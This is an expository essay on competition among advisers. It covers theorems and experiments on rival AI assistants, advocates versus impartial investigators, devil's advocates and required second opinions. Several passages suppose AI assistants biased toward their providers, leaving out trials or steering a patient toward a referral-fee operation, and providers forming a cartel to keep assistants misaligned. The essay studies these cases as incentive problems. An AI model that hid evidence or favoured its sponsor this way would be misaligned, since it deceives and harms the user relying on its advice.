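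Whether a coalition could defeat the guarantee depends on the weights. In the example with two rival drugs, the two providers' payoffs add up to twice the patient's benefit, so any agreement that hurts her leaves them worse off in total, and a cartel would have nothing to share. With the insurer, the weights are unequal and a cartel becomes possible. Suppose the patient would lose 0.05 by taking a drug. If she takes it, each drug company's provider gains 0.15 and the insurer loses 0.25, for a combined gain of 0.05. The drug companies could pay the insurer to keep its assistant no better than theirs, and all three would profit.

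The proof requires only that no provider passes up a profitable switch to the aligned policy. This is a much weaker assumption than equilibrium play, which may be hard to achieve in practice because, according to a 2024 result by Hossain and colleagues that Yachbes and Tardos cite, even working out one sender's best policy against its rivals can be computationally intractable.

But the provider must be able to build an aligned assistant. Collina and colleagues offer a second explanation of how the condition might arise, in which every developer aims at the user's real interests and misses at random, so that the errors average out. A developer that tried and failed to build an aligned assistant can't then switch to one, so in this case they treat the AI systems themselves as the players, each choosing how to talk to the user in pursuit of its own slightly wrong aims. By their formula, 355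 assistants with independent errors are enough for three treatments, ten possible states of the patient's spine, an *ε* of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

The assistants also have to stay different from one another. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Raghavan in which competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. If the assistants' biases also became similar, they would no longer cancel out.

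### Experiments on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect assistants can come close to a user's aims. They had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while answering as an everyday person with common sense. These scores stood in for the user's judgements. A related model wrote 100 rephrasings of the prompt, and gpt-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each one, which gave 100 imperfect "assistants". A second test used real viewers' average ratings from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, as the user's judgements, and the assistants were again 100 prompt variants.

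With all 100 variants available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single variant's on ETHICS and about 71% lower on MovieLens. When the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the reduction stayed at about 52% on ETHICS and rose to about 75% on MovieLens. Results were similar when the variants came from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios.

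Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single variant. This counts against the idea that developers miss the target at random. If the variants had erred in random directions, a plain average of 100 would have been close to the target, so they presumably shared some of their errors.

The researchers fitted the weights to preferences they already knew, then measured the error on items they had held back. This is a fair test of the condition, since the theorem only requires that suitable weights exist. But the patient can't combine advice this way, because she has no correct answers to fit weights to. The researchers also measured average error, whereas the theorem's *ε* is the largest error over every action and state. They used 100 prompts to one model, which is a weak substitute for companies with rival sponsors.

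An opinion-poll test came closer to real disagreement. It compared individual Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best non-negative combination of models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as more models became available.

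Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of the selection game for small payoff tables with up to six assistants, each limited to a single message. The user's benefit never fell below the guaranteed level, as the theorem requires. In some cases it equaled that level with *ε* above zero, so no better general guarantee is possible. It was usually higher, and in most cases going from one assistant to two brought a significant gain. However, the assistants were represented only by their payoffs, and no experiment had real AI systems competing for a user.

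### Other models of committed rivals

Economists had already studied competition between senders who commit. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that it can increase or decrease how much the receiver learns. They identify a condition on the signals available to each sender that determines whether competition reveals at least as much as collusion, whatever the senders want. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they find that more competition tends to reveal more when senders can choose any signal, including one correlated with a rival's.

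*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies the setting closest to the selection game, since the receiver also deals with only one sender of her choice. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, she captures the whole value of the information in every equilibrium. Collina and colleagues point out that this result requires some chance that any given sender is perfectly aligned with her. Their own theorem instead requires the biases to cancel.

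Having more competitors can also help. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) find that each sender discloses more as the number of similar rivals grows, though disclosure is full only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) provide some evidence from a laboratory experiment with people, in which two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

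Rivalry can still fail to produce honest advice when each seller knows only about its own product. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study sellers who gain only when the buyer chooses their product, in a setting where the buyer can also choose nothing. Suppose two sellers each offer a drug that suits a patient with probability 0.3, independently. If both sellers' assistants are honest, and she picks at random when both drugs suit her, each seller makes a sale in about 26 cases out of 100. If one assistant also recommends its drug in 30 of the 70 cases where the drug doesn't suit her, she will still accept its recommendation whenever the rival makes none. That seller's sales then rise to 42, so honesty by both is not an equilibrium.

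Teja and colleagues' remedy is for the receiver to commit as well. They prove that, whatever her prior beliefs, she can announce a decision policy in advance that makes honesty an equilibrium and gives her the highest possible payoff. In this example, she could declare that she will refuse any drug unless the recommendation is certain to be right, so that exaggeration loses sales. But real medical evidence is never certain, and a patient in pain might find it hard to stick to such a rule.

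### Many users with different aims

Providers serve many people who want different things, and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. If each provider can offer every user a separate policy, every user gets close to what an aligned assistant would give her. Only some group of providers has to satisfy a version of the condition, and the providers in it may know different things. The benchmark is then weaker, because the imaginary aligned assistant has only the information that everyone in the group shares. If only one provider knows about the missing physiotherapy trials, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the patient will hear of them.

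The guarantee can fail when a provider must offer everyone the same policy, as it does when it releases a model for anyone to download. Suppose provider 1 gains a little if one patient learns the truth but gains more if a second patient stays uninformed, and provider 2 has the same preferences with the patients swapped. A common policy informs both patients or neither, so revealing nothing is an equilibrium for the two providers, even though the condition holds exactly. A stronger condition prevents this when a provider can disclose everything it knows. It requires a group of providers whose preferences are each a weighted sum of the users' preferences, with every user given positive weight by at least one provider in the group. In tests on the same kind of polling data, with demographic groups as the users, the fitting error was roughly 30 to 40% larger for this stronger condition than for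 the original one.

When a provider uses one policy for all users, a new user whom it prefers to keep ignorant also gives it a reason to keep everyone ignorant. With separate policies, the earlier users keep their guarantee.

However, separate policies make the assistants harder to rank. In the model, each user sees only the policies offered to her and knows exactly how good they are. A real patient would depend on other people's tests and reviews, and reviewers can report only on the version of the assistant that the provider chose to show them.

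## Advocates, impartial investigators and appointed dissenters

Before an adviser can decide whether to share the facts, somebody often has to spend time and money finding them. The patient with the damaged disc could hire one fair-minded person to look into everything, or she could hire two people and ask each to make the case for one side. English and American courts rely mostly on partisans, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why that may be sensible, even though the fair-minded person sounds like the better choice. An *advocate* is an adviser who is rewarded when a particular side wins. An *impartial investigator* looks for evidence on all sides and has no reward tied to any of them.

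### Paying one person to look at both sides

Suppose the patient currently takes painkillers and sees a physiotherapist once a week. There may be evidence that she needs an operation, and there may also be evidence that her back will heal if she stops treatment altogether. Searching for either kind takes a day and has a 50% chance of success, independently of the other search. She has the operation if only evidence for operating turns up, and stops treatment if only evidence for stopping turns up. If neither turns up, or both do and cancel out, she carries on as before.

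The decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator works, so she can't pay him for effort. Paying him for evidence is also difficult, because an outsider couldn't easily verify what he had found. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which restates and extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model, explains that decisions are easier to verify than information. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore let pay depend only on the decision.

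| What a single investigator does | Chance that she changes treatment | Chance that she carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Searches neither side | 0% | 100% |
| Searches one side | 50% | 50% |
| Searches both sides | 50% | 50% |

If he searches both sides, he finds evidence for the operation alone a quarter of the time and evidence for stopping alone a quarter of the time. Half the time he finds both or neither, and she changes nothing. So a reward for a change of treatment will pay for one day's work but not for two. If she offers more for one decision than for the other, he will search only on the better-paid side. If she pays him when nothing changes, he can earn the money without searching. With these probabilities, no combination of rewards gets him to do both searches.

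When evidence is harder to find, she can get both searches, but she has to overpay. With a 25% chance of success, a second search raises the chance of a change from 25% to 37.5%. She would have to promise eight days' wages for a change, an average of three days' wages for two days' work. This assumes that he commits to both searches in advance. If he can see the first result before starting the second search, he will stop if he has found evidence, since finding evidence for the other side would cost him the reward. If he already has both kinds of evidence, he can still earn the reward by hiding one.

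Two advocates solve the problem. Suppose the patient promises four days' wages to one advocate if she has the operation, and the same amount to the other if she stops treatment. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time and so expects one day's wages for one day's work. An advocate who doesn't search can't win. His rival may find something that cancels his evidence, but being idle wouldn't prevent that. In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, a reward of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] just covers the cost.

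The case for advocates thus requires only that the investigator dislike unpaid work, not that he be biased or dishonest. An investigator who cares about his reputation or takes pride in being thorough might search both sides for a flat fee, which would make the case much weaker. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information provided as well as on the decision.

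### What advocates cost

In the simple model the patient pays her advocates exactly what their work costs. Beniers and colleagues show that this no longer holds once a search can last for two periods, because one advocate may find something while the other is still looking. Say there is a three-in-four chance that evidence for a side exists, and a day's search finds existing evidence two times in three. The first day's search then succeeds half the time. If it fails, evidence is less likely to exist, so a second day's search succeeds only a third of the time.

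If the advocate for the operation succeeds on the first day, his rival can no longer win, only force a draw. She will keep working only if the patient also pays for a draw. But an advocate can get a draw without doing anything, so the reward for winning has to be higher still. By Beniers and colleagues' formulas, under the cheapest contract the patient pays each advocate three days' wages for a draw and six for a win. Each advocate then expects three days' wages for an average of a day and a half of work, an excess that economists call a *rent*.

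The advocates earn less rent if they take turns. If one searches for two days and the other searches for the next two, the patient can set the second advocate's rewards after seeing what the first one found. Each advocate's rent falls from a day and a half's wages to half a day's, but the patient waits four days for a decision instead of two. Beniers and colleagues see this trade-off in government budgets, where ministries first argue for more spending and the finance ministry then argues for cuts.

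The arguments so far do not account for concealment. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, compare two interested parties with an investigator who searches as much as both of them combined and always reports truthfully. Suppose that one side is right and that each of two searches has a 50% chance of proving it. The investigator produces the proof 75% of the time, but the parties produce it only 50% of the time, because the side that is wrong conceals the proof if it finds it.

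The two models differ mainly on how much work an impartial investigator will do. Iossa and Palumbo also treat the parties as a check on the judge or official who decides, since he may have aims of his own and a party can appeal. A party also knows that the evidence its opponent withholds tends to favour its own side, so it can better judge when to contest a decision. They conclude that the parties should supply the evidence when the official has wide discretion, and that an investigator should supply it when fixed rules bind him.

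### When a rival makes an adviser search less

Dewatripont and Tirole's patient chooses how to reward her advocates, but a real patient more often hears from people who already have a stake, such as a clinic that wants her to have surgery and an insurer that doesn't. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, show that facing an opponent can make each side work less hard.

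Suppose the operation is equally likely to be right or wrong for her. The clinic's adviser has a 50% chance of learning which it is, and he reports good news but hides bad news. If he is silent, she can't tell whether he found nothing or is hiding bad news, so she should lower her probability that the operation is right to one third. He would therefore gain a lot from finding good news, because it would raise her belief from one third to certainty.

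The insurer may also have an adviser, who has the same chance of learning the truth and hides whatever favours the operation. If both advisers are silent, her suspicions of them cancel out and her belief returns to one half. Good news then raises it by a half instead of two thirds. The clinic's adviser gains a quarter less from finding good news, because his rival's silence has already raised her belief.

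In this example, the patient still has a smaller expected squared error with two opposed advisers than with the clinic's adviser alone, as long as each of the two learns the truth more than a third of the time. If the weaker incentive pushes them below that, she does better with one. Kartik and colleagues prove that extra experts can harm a decision-maker in this way whether they are like-minded or opposed. Their result depends on experts valuing each increase in her belief equally, and an adviser who only needs to get her past some threshold might behave differently. In later work, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that extra advisers can also harm her when disclosing evidence is itself costly.

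Xu and Suen (2012) explain in *Investment in Concealable Information* why banning concealment can backfire. An adviser who must report everything he finds expects the good and bad news to balance out, so he has no reason to search. Some freedom to hide results gives him a reason, and the patient may learn more. Xu and Suen also find that an adviser has less incentive to conceal evidence when someone else can obtain independent information. Competing advisers may therefore conceal less evidence but also search less for it.

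### Who has to prove the case

Lawyers call a procedure *adversarial* when the parties gather and present the evidence, and *inquisitorial* when the judge or an investigator does. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) presents a result favouring the adversarial procedure, which Vaccari qualifies. Shin's result holds even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because she can decide who bears the burden of proof.

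For example, a clinic claims that its operation is safer than the usual one, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the clinic can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, a patients' group can disprove it 30% of the time. When neither side proves anything, the claim is seven times as likely to be false as true, so the arbitrator should rule against the clinic. She will be wrong only when the claim is true and the clinic can't prove it, which is 5% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone and learns the truth 60% of the time, the average of the parties' chances, has to guess in the other 40% of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so she is wrong 20% of the time overall.

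The patient gains an advantage here only because she knows that the clinic is better informed. If both sides had a 60% chance of proving the truth, she would learn nothing from their silence and would do no better than by investigating alone. She can apply the same reasoning to her assistant only if she knows what it should have been able to find.

Evidence often favours one side to some degree without settling the matter. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model a court that compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence and an inquisitor who averages a sample. Suppose the pieces of evidence are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the court takes the midpoint of what the parties show it. With nine pieces each, the parties will show about 90 and 10, and the court will settle on 50. If one side can gather nine pieces and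 the other only one, they will show about 90 and 50, and the court will settle on 70. An inquisitor's average would be near 50 either way, but she may have fewer pieces, since the parties usually know more. The paper finds that neither procedure is always better.

Unequal wealth is a serious problem for advocacy in other models too. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each side's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, and the resulting inequality may be large enough to make the inquisitorial procedure preferable. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) shows that the parties' interpretations can also bias a court's decision. The decision leans towards the party with the less likely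 and more extreme reading of the evidence, though this bias disappears as evidence accumulates.

### Experiments on the two procedures

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a fictional stabbing case. One man had knocked another down in a tavern and thrown something at him, and the second had stabbed the first with a piece of glass. The issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students bought facts with points that they believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

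The researchers told half the students to advance one party's interests and tied part of their pay to the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and these students' pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured a given side. Afterwards they paired the students' presentations to see what a judge would have heard.

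| Who presented | Balance of the facts they found | Balance of the facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two impartial attorneys | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two impartial attorneys | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two advocates | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One advocate (his side first) and one impartial attorney | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate (his side first) and one impartial attorney | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
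| One advocate (his side first) and one impartial attorney | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Opposing advocates brought out more of the weaker side's facts. Advocates who found the evidence was against them kept buying facts and ended with 26 on average, compared with about 20 for impartial attorneys in the same position. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, advocates bought no more than impartial attorneys did. The judge heard between 18 and 20 different facts in total from every kind of pair, with no reliable difference between them.

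The impartial students spent their own points on facts even though they gained nothing from the verdict, so these results don't support the fear that impartial investigators won't make an effort. But law students in a short experiment may be unusually conscientious, and a paid investigator with many cases might not be.

Whether 36–64 is better than 25–75 depends on what the attorneys would have found with unlimited time. Lind and colleagues point out that the losing advocate's extra work corrected for bad luck if the early facts were unrepresentative, but made a weak case look stronger than it was if those facts were a fair sample.

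The advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, but they hid slightly less when they believed the other attorney was an advocate too. Lind and colleagues suspected that keen advocates misread some damaging facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this research in 1977, suggested that the students may have expected the opponent to reveal those facts anyway and preferred to mention them first, as defence lawyers do with a client's criminal record. Diamond and Zeisel's explanation also fits Xu and Suen's finding about concealment.

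An earlier 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether the procedure could counteract a decision-maker's prior expectations. The researchers first read half their subjects a series of cases in which the kind of action at issue had usually been unlawful. Every subject then heard 50 short statements about a new case, 25 on each side. Some heard them all from one presenter, and others heard each side from a separate presenter. The earlier cases influenced the verdicts more when there was only one presenter. The evidence was identical, so hearing it from two opposed people must have changed how the subjects treated it. This is encouraging for a patient whose expectations come from a year of reading one assistant's summaries.

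Diamond and Zeisel were sceptical about applying the results to courts. A student with one case may work hard on it when the facts look bad, but a public defender with many cases may seek a plea bargain and turn to a client he can help more. They also thought some of the experiments parodied inquisitorial procedure. In real European courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished.

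Later experiments looked at facts that one side wants to hide. In a study that Block, Parker and colleagues published in 2000, the party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", held information that would discredit him. When only he knew about it, a referee who controlled the questioning uncovered the truth more often than the opposing parties did. When his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue to what he was hiding, questioning by the parties worked better. An opponent can't ask about something he has no reason to suspect, and a physiotherapist who doesn't know that the patient's assistant has left out half the trials is in the same position.

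Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which nobody brought out the decisive facts. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure has an advantage only if the decision-maker draws the right conclusion when the better-informed side has nothing to show, and the decision-makers in the experiment mostly did not. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the money equally between the parties. Block and Parker's 2004 follow-up article found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in such cases.

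### Advocacy around a president

The political scientist Alexander George applied the idea to government in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He wanted American presidents to hear well-prepared officials argue for different policies before choosing one. He did not expect this to happen by itself, because officials often bargain among themselves and bring the president a single agreed recommendation.

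The conditions for George's system are hard to meet. The advocates must not differ too much in information, staff, influence or skill at arguing, and there must be enough time for a real debate. The president also needs a neutral manager, whom George called a custodian. The custodian strengthens weak advocates, finds someone to argue for a neglected option, and brings in other sources of information when the president depends too much on one. The custodian should not promote his own policies, because he would then be competing in a debate he controls.

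The condition about resources matches the example in which one side has nine pieces of evidence and the other has one. The public interest groups in Wagner's study also had the right to be heard, but they had no custodian to equip them to oppose industry.

The custodian decides which advocates a president hears and when the debate has gone on long enough, which gives him much of the power that Han Fei feared in a minister. To limit this risk, George proposes giving the job to someone with no policy to defend. A national security adviser rarely fits that description for long, because presidents also want his opinion.

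In 1976 the US government tried a more limited kind of competition. Critics such as Albert Wohlstetter had argued that official estimates repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. George H. W. Bush, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), agreed to let outside experts review the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and write their own assessments. The experts formed three panels. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that the agency had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions.

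People still disagree about whether the exercise was useful. Pipes maintained that the agency's analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that it took outsiders to challenge this. A Senate subcommittee criticised the narrow range of views on his panel in 1978. Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, compared the panel's forecasts with what happened and found that it had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. That error doesn't show that the agency's assumptions were sound, and challenging them could have been useful even if the panel's own conclusions were wrong.

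The design was weak, though. Pipes and his colleagues had already taken a grim view of Soviet intentions, while the agency's analysts were supposed to be impartial, and no third team argued that the agency had overstated the threat. The arrangement resembles Lind and colleagues' pairing of an advocate with an impartial attorney, in which the judge received a 60–40 split in the advocate's favour from a balanced set of facts. Team B also worked from the agency's own evidence, so it could challenge the analysts' inferences but add little to the facts.

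### Real disagreement and assigned disagreement

Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, ask whether a decision-maker should prefer an adviser who disagrees with her over one who thinks as she does. In their model, everyone wants the decision to match the truth, but people start with different beliefs about it. The adviser can work to obtain evidence and then show or hide it.

Suppose a patient thinks an operation would help her by 40 points out of 100, and her surgeon thinks 60. Each would move their estimate halfway towards the result of any new test. The surgeon expects a result of about 60, which would raise her estimate to 50, so he has a reason to get the test done. An adviser who agrees with her expects a result of about 40, which on average would leave her estimate unchanged, so he wants the test only because it would make her decision more accurate.

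The test only halves the disagreement, leaving the two of them 10 points apart after any given result. The drawback of this remaining disagreement is that the surgeon will hide some results that he thinks would lead her to the wrong decision. She knows this and discounts the operation if he shows her nothing, which gives him a second reason to look for evidence. Che and Kartik call this the motive to avoid prejudice.

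They prove that some difference of opinion is always better than none. When the difference is small, the adviser hides so little evidence that the loss is negligible, but his wish to persuade the decision-maker makes him work noticeably harder. The best amount of disagreement will vary, and a large difference can do more harm through hidden evidence than good through extra effort.

A difference in preferences doesn't work in the same way. A surgeon who wants a referral fee but agrees with the patient about the facts doesn't expect a test to move her towards surgery on average. The fee gives him a reason to hide bad results but not a wish to persuade her. If he also believes that the evidence will favour surgery, however, the fee can strengthen his wish to persuade. Che and Kartik call such an adviser a zealot, and find that he searches harder than a sceptic, who has the same fee but doubts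 that the evidence will help him. Both of the surgeon's extra reasons to search disappear if the patient hands him the decision, because he then has nobody to persuade.

When no one disagrees, a group can appoint someone to do so, called a *devil's advocate* after the Catholic official who argued against proposals to declare someone a saint. In Che and Kartik's terms, this person plays the role of a dissenter but lacks the belief that makes a dissenter search for evidence. A group could reward the devil's advocate for winning, as Dewatripont and Tirole's patient does, but it usually just asks for objections.

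Even so, appointed critics seem to do some good. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions with devil's advocacy, in which they received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it, than with the recommendation alone. Schwenk found no comparable advantage for dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which a second plan built on opposite assumptions competes with the first.

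*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with several versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of the devil's advocates. In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and a slightly different team found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held. These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with having no critic at all. An assigned critic appears to be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

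A role can also change what its holder believes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role makes people interpret evidence and judge a case in their side's favour. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that this happens quickly and is hard to undo. So a devil's advocate who keeps the job long enough may come to believe what he argues. He might then search harder, but the patient could no longer get an unbiased opinion by asking him privately.

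Calling someone a devil's advocate can do harm when the person really disagrees. George Ball, a senior official under President Johnson, opposed escalation in Vietnam, and people in the administration described him as its devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had also worked in the administration, wrote in 1968 that this made Ball's objections easier to tolerate. Ball could feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues could feel that they had listened, but the policy did not change.

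The patient can easily appoint a devil's advocate by telling her assistant to argue against the operation. She will probably get some objections worth raising with a surgeon, but they come from the same records, and the company that provides the assistant still earns the referral fee. A second AI system arguing the opposite side might have less reason to protect the first, but she would then have to judge between them. A surgeon who doubts that she needs the operation and wants to find out has a reason to order the scan that neither system has asked for.

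## Second opinions and required reviews

A *second opinion* is a fresh judgement on the same question from an adviser who did not give the first one. A surgeon gives one when he examines the patient with the damaged disc and tells her whether he would operate, even if he agrees with her assistant. The second adviser starts with the question, whereas an advocate starts with an answer and gains if it wins. A second opinion also comes before the decision and leaves it with the patient. In an appeal, the reviewer usually looks for a mistake in a decision somebody has already made, and has the power to overturn it.

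Some reviews called second opinions are closer to appeals, for example when a surgeon only checks the assistant's summary for errors.

A second opinion on an operation can be optional, offered by default or required. If it is optional, the patient has to think of it, find a second adviser and usually pay. If it is offered by default, somebody books the appointment for her and it goes ahead unless she declines. If it is required, the operation can't go ahead, or her insurer won't pay for it, until a second adviser has reported. After such a *required review*, she may still be free to have the operation even if the reviewer advises against it.

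An optional second opinion has a weakness as a check on capture, because the person being advised will ask for one only if something makes her suspicious, and the assistant controls most of what could make her suspicious. Cost, delay and the fear of insulting their first adviser also put people off. Robertson concludes in *Biased Advice* that laypeople are poor judges of when they need unbiased advice, so the market may not provide it. He thinks mandatory or subsidised second opinions are likely to help.

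### What a second opinion adds when both advisers are equally good

Suppose the patient's question has a yes-or-no answer, each adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 patients, 64 will hear the right answer from both advisers and 4 will hear the wrong answer from both. The other 32 will hear different answers, and the first adviser will be right for 16 of them. Whichever adviser the patients follow when the two disagree, 80 of the 100 will end up with the right answer, the same number as if none had asked for a second opinion.

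She does learn how confident to be. When the advisers agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, about 94%, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Knowing this helps only if she can act on it, most obviously by asking a third adviser.

The third adviser will be right in about 26 of the 32 disputed cases, which raises the patient's accuracy to 89.6%. Every patient pays for a second consultation and 32 in 100 pay for a third, an average of 1.32 extra consultations each. Dividing the gain of 9.6 percentage points by 1.32 gives about 7%, so the policy is worthwhile if one consultation costs less than about 7% of what the patient would lose by a wrong decision. If that loss is equivalent to £20,000, she should be willing to pay up to about £1,450 for each consultation.

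Once two advisers have disagreed, a third is worth much more than that, because he raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80%. She should be willing to pay him up to 30% of the loss. Paying for a second opinion and then stopping makes little sense unless she can do something else about a disagreement.

Suppose, for example, that she can wait, and that three more months of physiotherapy would settle the question but be a quarter as bad for her as a wrong decision. She wouldn't wait after hearing one adviser, since the expected loss from following his advice is only a fifth of the loss from a wrong decision. But if a second adviser disagrees, the expected loss from deciding at once rises to a half, so she should wait. Out of 100 patients, 4 make the wrong decision and 32 wait, for a total loss equivalent to 12 wrong decisions instead of 20. The second opinion is then worth getting even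 without a third adviser, provided its burden is less than 8% of the loss from a wrong decision.

If the second adviser is right 90% of the time, the patient should follow him whatever the first adviser says. If she wants an estimate of some quantity, such as her recovery time, she can average the two answers. When two surgeons' estimates are each typically off by four weeks, and their errors are independent and lean in no particular direction, the average is typically off by about 2.8 weeks.

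All these figures would be less favourable if the advisers tended to make the same mistakes. They also cover only honest errors, whereas an assistant that stands to earn a referral fee may change its answer when it has competition.

### Required reviews in medicine

In the 1970s and 1980s, some American insurers and public health programmes began to require a second surgeon's opinion before paying for certain non-urgent operations. A natural way to judge such a programme is by its *non-confirmation rate*, the share of recommended operations that the second surgeon opposes. Its managers can also count the operations avoided and compare the savings with the cost of the consultations.

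*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) cites a 1982 study by Martin and colleagues and a later study as evidence that second opinions reduce unnecessary surgery. It is harder to establish that the avoided operations were unnecessary, as the 80% example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 patients need an operation, and patients have it only if two surgeons recommend it.

| | One surgeon decides | Two surgeons must agree |
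|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the operation and have it | 40 | 32 |
| Patients who need the operation and don't have it | 10 | 18 |
| Patients who don't need the operation and have it | 10 | 2 |
| Patients who don't need the operation and don't have it | 40 | 48 |

The second surgeon opposes 16 of the 50 operations that the first one recommends, a non-confirmation rate of 32%. The programme avoids those 16 operations and saves their full cost, but 8 of the 16 patients needed the operation. The number of correct decisions remains at 80, because the requirement prevents 8 unnecessary operations and 8 necessary ones.

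That may still be a good exchange, because a patient can often have a wrongly skipped operation later but can't undo an unnecessary one. Neither the non-confirmation rate nor the number of operations avoided can show whether it is. An evaluator would have to follow the patients who went ahead despite the second surgeon's objection and those who didn't, long enough to compare how they fared, and even then the two groups might differ in other ways.

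Total rates of surgery are hard to interpret for a different reason. If fewer people have operations after a programme starts, reviewers may have prevented some of the operations. But the first surgeons may also have become more cautious because they expected a review, and some patients may have given up because of the extra appointment. Greater caution among surgeons would be a success that the non-confirmation rate doesn't measure, because when a surgeon no longer recommends a doubtful operation, the reviewer has no recommendation to reject.

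A 2017 study at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that receives many difficult cases, compared the diagnosis each patient arrived with to the clinic's final diagnosis. The clinic often changed the original diagnosis or made it more precise. Its specialists probably had more tests and more time than the referring doctors, which is some reason to trust them when the two differed. However, this kind of comparison uses the later diagnosis as the standard and has no independent way to check it. Doctors also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so disagreement would probably be less common among ordinary patients. A more precise diagnosis also doesn't always lead to a different treatment.

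Hospitals also use required reviews for narrower questions. Sah and Loewenstein's later citation, a 1999 study by Kronz and colleagues, examined a hospital's rule that its own pathologists must re-read tissue samples from patients referred from elsewhere. A second pathologist can find a misread slide, but if the first doctor took the sample from the wrong place, both pathologists will examine the wrong tissue.

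### How the prospect of a second opinion changes the first

Sah and Loewenstein ran four experiments on how an adviser with a conflict of interest behaves when he knows that someone else will advise the same person. In the first, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 301 were filled in. The person he advised saw only nine of the dots and won a $5 voucher for estimating the number filled in to within ten. The adviser got $5 if that person guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was too high by 100 or more. Some people also heard from a second adviser, who could study the whole grid but didn't know the exact number, and who earned $5 only if the estimate was accurate.

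Knowing about the second adviser made the first adviser's advice worse. Advisers who knew overstated the number by 173 dots on average, compared with 105 for those who had no second adviser or didn't know about one. The share who exaggerated enough to make the other person lose the prize rose from about 51% to 79%.

A second, unbiased adviser still helped the people receiving the advice. Of those who heard both advisers, 48% won the prize, compared with 29% of those who heard only the biased one. With two advisers, the success rate was about the same whether or not the first adviser had known about the second. However, the people receiving the advice knew how each adviser was paid and gave more weight to the unbiased one.

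In the second experiment, some people could buy the second opinion for $2. First advisers exaggerated more even when a second opinion was only a possibility. They overstated the number by 173 dots on average, compared with 112 when no second opinion was available and 183 when one was certain. When a second opinion was certain, they also rated exaggeration as less unethical. Sah and Loewenstein think that a second adviser gives first advisers an excuse to put their own interests first.

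About 71% of people who could buy the second opinion did so. The more they trusted the first adviser, the less likely they were to buy it. But on average, buyers had received no more biased advice than non-buyers. Trust was therefore a poor guide to whether people needed a second opinion, which supports Robertson's case against leaving the choice entirely to the layperson.

The third experiment varied the quality and price of the optional second opinion. A good second adviser knew the exact number, while a poor one saw the grid for only ten seconds. The price was either 50 cents or $3.

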